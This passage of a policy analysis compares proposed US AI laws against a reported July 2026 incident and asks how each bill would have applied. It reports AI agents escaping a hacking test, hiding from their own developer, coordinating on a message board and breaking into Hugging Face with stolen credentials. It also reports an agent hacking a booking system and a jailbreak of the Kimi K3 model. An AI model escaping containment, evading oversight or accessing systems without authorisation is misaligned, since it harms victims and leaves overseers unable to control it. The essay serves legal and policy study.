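Other sponsors want someone to check AI systems before they do harm. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Warner's June draft is mainly a consumer and competition measure. It would help people authorise an agent to act for them on large online platforms and would create an FTC registry of trusted agents, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026). Agents would have to show other websites that they had valid authorisation. This approach works well for shopping assistants, but it would have done little about the agents in July, which were not offered to consumers and used stolen credentials.

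A bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the standards institute NIST a year to write standards for identifying agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Gottheimer wants companies to "know exactly who's behind" the agents on their networks. Hugging Face went a week without knowing who was behind the agents on its network, but an agent hiding from its own developer is unlikely to identify itself to a victim. The standards would be more useful if they tied identity to the computers an agent runs on instead of to what the agent discloses.

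Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed the most ambitious framework. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, led to the narrower FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would require model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits, with duties varying by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

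Government-licensed auditors would judge whether a very large developer's own safety plan was adequate. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that this is better than writing technical standards into a statute because the methods can change as models do. NetChoice, a tech industry group, objected that the framework's audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Confidentiality rules can reduce that risk considerably, but it is harder to stop auditors from being lenient with the companies that pay them.

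Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Developers could not deploy a system without taking part. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote this September. Government testers would depend less on the companies than private auditors do, but a check before release could easily miss a model that the developer only uses internally. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, proposed giving independent researchers the same access as employees throughout development, which would come closer to addressing what went wrong in July.

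| Bill and class | Agency | Who is covered | Mental element | Disclosure | Safeguards | Penalty | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act: product | Courts; attorneys general can sue | Developers and, in some cases, deployers of any size | Lack of reasonable care, or none under strict liability | Evidence in lawsuits | Reasonable design and warnings | Damages; civil penalties of no stated amount | Displaces only conflicting law; states can go further |
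| AI Agent Accountability Act: crime | Justice Department and state attorneys general | Operators and developers of AI agents | Knowledge for operators; "should have known" for developers | Evidence in investigations and lawsuits | Reasonable measures against hacking | Criminal and civil liability | No preemption reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act: security | Homeland Security | Companies with $500 million in revenue from a system that took over $100 million of computing | None | Confidential report in 15 days | Ability to restrict or shut down a system | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million over emergency orders | No preemption clause |
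| AI AGENT Act: consumer protection | FTC, with standards from NIST | Agent providers and large platforms | None described | Proof of authorisation to websites | Vetting and a registry | FTC action against untrustworthy agents | None described |
| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill: standards | NIST | Mostly volunteers; pressure on federal contractors | None | Identity of an agent and its operator | NIST standards within a year | None for most organisations | None described |
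| FRONTIER Act: standards and audits | Licensed auditors under federal oversight | Frontier developers, with duties that vary by size | None | Model cards and incident reports | Risk plans and audits | Up to $1 million a day in the June draft | Three-year preemption in the June draft |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill: security testing | Energy Department | Developers of advanced AI | None | Information that the testers request | Testing before deployment | At least $1 million a day | No preemption clause |

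### The July break-in under the AI LEAD Act

Before OpenAI's test, the AI LEAD Act would have given the company a financial reason to take more care, because the bill counts testing, and even "unexpected skills or behaviors", as part of a product's design. It would not have imposed any specific rule. Lawyers who expected a lawsuit might have advised stopping the run when the first alert came on 27 June. The bill would have had no effect during the attack, because a judge can only act once somebody sues, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whose agents were responsible.

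In a later lawsuit, a judge would have to weigh two parts of the bill against each other. A claimant who alleges a defective design has to prove that a reasonable alternative existed "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI never sold the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. But the bill also defines a developer to include a company that builds an AI system for its own commercial use, which suggests that internal use can lead to liability.

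The second problem is that the bill is unclear about who can sue. Its definition of "claimant" includes companies, but the section that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. The people whose accounts the agents misused could therefore sue, but Hugging Face might have to rely on an attorney general to do so. A drafter could fix both problems in a few words.

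If the bill passes in 2027, it could still affect the July case, because it covers lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says this raises concerns about due process and fairness. Retroactive liability cannot make a test safer after a company has run it, although it might compensate the victims.

### The July break-in under the AI Agent Accountability Act

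OpenAI was both an operator and a developer, so the separate tests for each apply to it. As an operator, it would be liable only if somebody there knew that the agents would recklessly cause damage, and the published evidence does not show that anyone did.

The developer test is much easier to meet because, on the reported terms, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to access Hugging Face, which is the main obstacle under the present CFAA. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might be able to hack, since it was measuring how well they could. The main dispute would be whether its precautions were reasonable. Prosecutors could cite the ignored alert and the quick restart, and OpenAI could cite the repairs made before the restart.

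If the bill had already been law, it would in effect have required proper containment of the agents before the test began. During the attack, an engineer who discovered the agents inside Hugging Face would have had a strong personal reason to stop them. Afterwards, prosecutors could have used grand jury subpoenas and search warrants. But the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so Congress cannot use this bill to punish anyone for what happened in July 2026.

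### The July break-in under the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu told CNBC in August that unauthorised hacks by AI models were a reason to pass the bill this year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But the bill as written might not have covered the best-known of those hacks, because its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" has no such condition. The text is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so the drafters probably did not have an escape like this in mind.

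The revenue threshold creates another gap, because a company must have earned $500 million in the previous year from the technology in question. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, so Sol earned nothing in 2025, and OpenAI never offered the internal research model to customers. If each model counts as a separate technology, neither would have been covered in July. Homeland Security could fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do every year.

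If the bill had covered both models, OpenAI would have needed a way to stop them, but it presumably already had one before the attack. The failure on 27 June was that staff decided not to use it. During the attack, Homeland Security would not have known there was anything to stop. OpenAI connected its test to the break-in on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, 22 days after Hugging Face locked the agents out.

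The bill would have been more useful afterwards, when the department could have ordered OpenAI to preserve its models and records. But the duty to preserve them begins only with an order. If a company routinely deleted its transcripts after two weeks, the evidence could be gone before the report arrived. An automatic duty to keep records from the moment of discovery would close this gap at little cost.

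The bill also does not count a lapse as a violation if a technical defect caused it and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception is reasonable for a form filed late, but it is risky because it could also excuse a shutdown switch that failed during an emergency.

Of the three bills, the criminal one fits the July facts best and the security one fits them worst, but only the security bill would let an official intervene in a long-running incident. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for the FRONTIER Act to include language on containing AI (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A direct duty to contain dangerous tests would address the July failure without anyone first having to decide whether it was a defect or a crime.

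### Developer or operator

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian user who wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. The user's AI agent allegedly got one by breaking into the booking system and taking another customer's place. The user had no good way to predict this, but the developer could have trained the agent not to do it, which would have protected every booking system at once. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, which in this case is the developer.

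The party responsible for harm is often the operator, who chooses the agent's task, gives it passwords and may switch off its safeguards. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have the strongest reason to want operators held responsible, because they cannot monitor or shut down other people's copies. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument, since the company used an open-weight model to analyse the attack after commercial models refused.

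Critics of open models point out that users can remove the safeguards. The British security company Mindgard got the Chinese model Kimi K3 to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer that knows safeguards are easy to remove can't reasonably rely on them as its only precaution. But holding the developer liable for every later misuse would probably end most open releases by companies that US courts can reach, leaving open models to be released mainly by companies outside the courts' reach.

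The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint a representative in the United States who can receive lawsuits. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place. An American start-up that built its product on Kimi could have to pay for design mistakes made by Kimi's developer in Beijing. Victims would have someone to sue, and American companies would have a reason to examine foreign models before using them. But a small company may have no practical way to do so, and the bill, unlike the EU's directive, has no exemption for free software.

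### Knowledge or negligence

A knowledge test would strengthen the incentive that criminal law already gives companies not to look for problems. Staff who dismissed the June alert would be better off than staff who investigated it and found how much control the agents had. A "should have known" test removes that advantage. It also makes sense for a company that sells a powerful technology to keep up with its competitors' disclosures.

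Negligence is an unusual basis for a serious crime, however, and this version could cover many people. Nearly every good programming model can hack to some extent, so its developer would almost automatically meet the first half of the developer test. A jury would then judge the safeguards after seeing them fail. Security researchers have particular reason to worry, because they build hacking agents to find flaws before criminals do. The Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith researchers would give them only limited protection, since a later administration could withdraw it and it doesn't bind civil plaintiffs. The statute itself should exempt authorised testing, but only when the tester takes reasonable steps to contain it.

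Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, doubts that the current CFAA fits these hacks. He told Johnson that amending it might not help either, because such laws are supposed to be technology neutral. If Congress writes a rule only for AI agents, courts will have to decide which programs count as agents, and developers will have a reason to argue that theirs do not. Congress could instead punish anyone who recklessly releases software that breaks into computers by itself, whether that software is an AI agent or a worm.

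Recklessness is also the standard Hawley mentioned when he first described the bill. The GUARD Act, a bill on the US Senate calendar, provides a precedent. As introduced, it would criminalize offering a chatbot with reckless disregard for the risk that the chatbot will encourage minors to engage in sexual conduct. A drafter could use recklessness for prison and large criminal fines and leave negligence to civil suits. Prosecutors would lose some cases they might win under a "should have known" standard, but companies would still pay damages for ordinary carelessness.

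### Size thresholds

A law that applied to every developer would require the same paperwork from a university laboratory as from OpenAI. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, says it focuses on "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. Large developers can afford auditors, and for now they have the most capable systems. But the harm an agent does is not closely related to its developer's revenue. A small company with revenue far below $500 million can download a large model, remove its safeguards and give it to customers.

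The choice of unit also matters. The Kill Switch Act measures computing power by what it would cost at the "prevailing market price", while California's SB 53 counts operations and draws the line at 10²⁶. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a model at California's threshold would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

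If an hour on one chip costs $2, the model's computing cost is about $139 million, which meets the Kill Switch Act's computing test. If the price falls to $1.40, the cost is $97 million and the same model no longer meets the test, although it is just as dangerous. Falling prices would therefore weaken the bill every year unless Homeland Security adjusted the dollar threshold.

Counting operations avoids that problem, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. The FRONTIER Act bases its duties on research and development spending. That test is harder to avoid by training more efficiently, but it can miss a newcomer that copies what others have learned. The best approach is probably to combine reporting and audits for large developers with a basic duty of care for anyone who runs a dangerous agent.

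### Protection for those who report

Some of OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board weeks before the attack. An employee who thought the response was too weak could have warned an official, but might have feared losing their job. The June draft of the Great American AI Act included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper (2026), while the AI LEAD Act and the AI Kill Switch Act have none. The industry can reasonably object that an employee may misunderstand a routine test, or reveal a flaw that attackers could use. Both risks are much smaller if the law protects only reports to a designated agency, not posts on social media.

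Companies want protection too. The Kill Switch Act exempts reports from public-records requests and tells officials to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, but it doesn't stop them from basing a fine on the report itself. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers a bigger incentive, immunity from liability for developers that accept outside audits and disclose information. That would encourage openness in advance, when it's most useful. But the stroke patient in the hospital example would get no compensation from a developer that met those conditions, even if its safeguard was bad. A narrower rule could bar regulators from punishing a company solely for what it promptly reports, while still letting victims sue.

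### Private suits

Agencies can choose not to act, or the White House can tell them not to. Private suits don't depend on either, and they compensate victims, which none of the daily fines would do. Liability also gives developers a reason to test before release, according to Axios. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further than the FRONTIER Act by making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Third parties include those who never used the product, which was Hugging Face's position.

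However, lawsuits come after the harm and can take years. Jurors in different states may reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguard, and a developer with a few million dollars may settle a weak claim because it cannot afford a trial. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues from a free-market position that Hawley's product and evaluation bills would set back American AI and the economy. This argument is stronger for small developers than for companies that spend billions on computers. A new federal right to sue may also be partly unnecessary. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that the common law is flexible enough to apply old liability principles to new situations, although he also asked Congress for strict liability in serious cases.

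Haykel's "net" is a compensation fund that would pay victims without arguments about fault. The United States has had one for vaccines since 1988, funded by a tax on each dose, which pays people who suffer recognised injuries. Vaccine injuries are easier to list in advance than the harms an AI agent might cause, so a fund would probably work best for a few well-defined harms, such as the cost of cleaning up after a break-in.

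### Preemption

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is probably the hardest choice politically. Developers already face state laws with different deadlines, and in September California enacted two more, SB 813 and AB 1405, on audits and independent safety assessments, according to the privacy association IAPP. One national rule would be cheaper to follow. Federal officials also have intelligence about foreign threats that states lack. And if a developer can't sell a different model in one state, that state can in effect set rules for the whole country.

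Supporters of state laws can point out that California regulated frontier models and sued OpenAI while Congress passed nothing on the subject. If a federal law displaced state rules immediately and federal officials then took two years to write regulations, developers might have almost no specific duties in the meantime. The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call, and DLA Piper concluded that three state laws on frontier developers could be among them. An expiry date limits how long a mistake lasts, but three years is a long time in AI. A drafter who wants a national rule could keep state laws in force until the federal regulations take effect.

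The AI LEAD Act takes the opposite approach and sets minimum protections. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could add stronger protections. That suits victims, but it would not give companies the single standard they want.

Federal rules can block injury suits even when the statute behind them has no preemption clause. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), an injured driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. Federal rules at the time deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Supreme Court held that her suit conflicted with that choice, even though the statute said that complying with federal rules did not excuse a company from common-law liability. The Kill Switch Act has no preemption clause, but it encourages Homeland Security to write graduated rules. If those rules allowed a developer to slow a model down, the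 developer could cite Geier against a victim who claimed that it should have shut the model off. Drafters who want to preserve such suits should say that the federal rules are only a minimum.

Drafters should also say whether a new law displaces general laws. California's case against OpenAI relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which apply to every kind of business. A clause that displaced any state law "relating to" frontier AI might end cases like that one, but a clause limited to laws written specifically for AI developers would not.

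### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. This removes one obstacle to new AI legislation, because Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker who warned in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", will no longer decide which bills reach the House floor. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Lieu has proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. The committee could help reconcile the rival bills or delay them while members hold hearings.

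A bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate, almost certainly including some from Republicans. It will also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, then told foreign leaders two weeks later that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation". At the September hearing, most Republicans other than Hawley stressed competition with China. OpenAI has asked Congress to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". That may make some Republicans more comfortable with a modest bill, but it is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a strong one.

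The FRONTIER Act, or something close to it, seems to have the best chance of passing. It has sponsors in both parties, relies on auditors instead of a new regulator, and could offer companies a national standard in exchange for more oversight. Democrats will have less reason to accept broad preemption now that they control both houses. Without it, the bill would lose much of its appeal to the industry and probably to Trump. A narrow reporting duty, or standards for federal contractors, would be easier to attach to a larger bill that Congress has to pass.

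The main product bill will need a new lead sponsor because Durbin is retiring. Hawley can reintroduce it, and Democrats generally favour letting injured people sue, but Trump would probably resist a bill that exposed every AI developer to lawsuits. The criminal bill has support from both parties and is easy to explain to voters, but its broad "should have known" test will probably have to be narrowed before many other senators agree to it. Free-market Republicans object to the Kill Switch Act because it lets officials shut down a commercial product, although the Commerce Department effectively did this to Anthropic in June with far fewer procedural protections. Another incident like the one at Hugging Face could quickly change the prospects of all three bills, especially if somebody is hurt.
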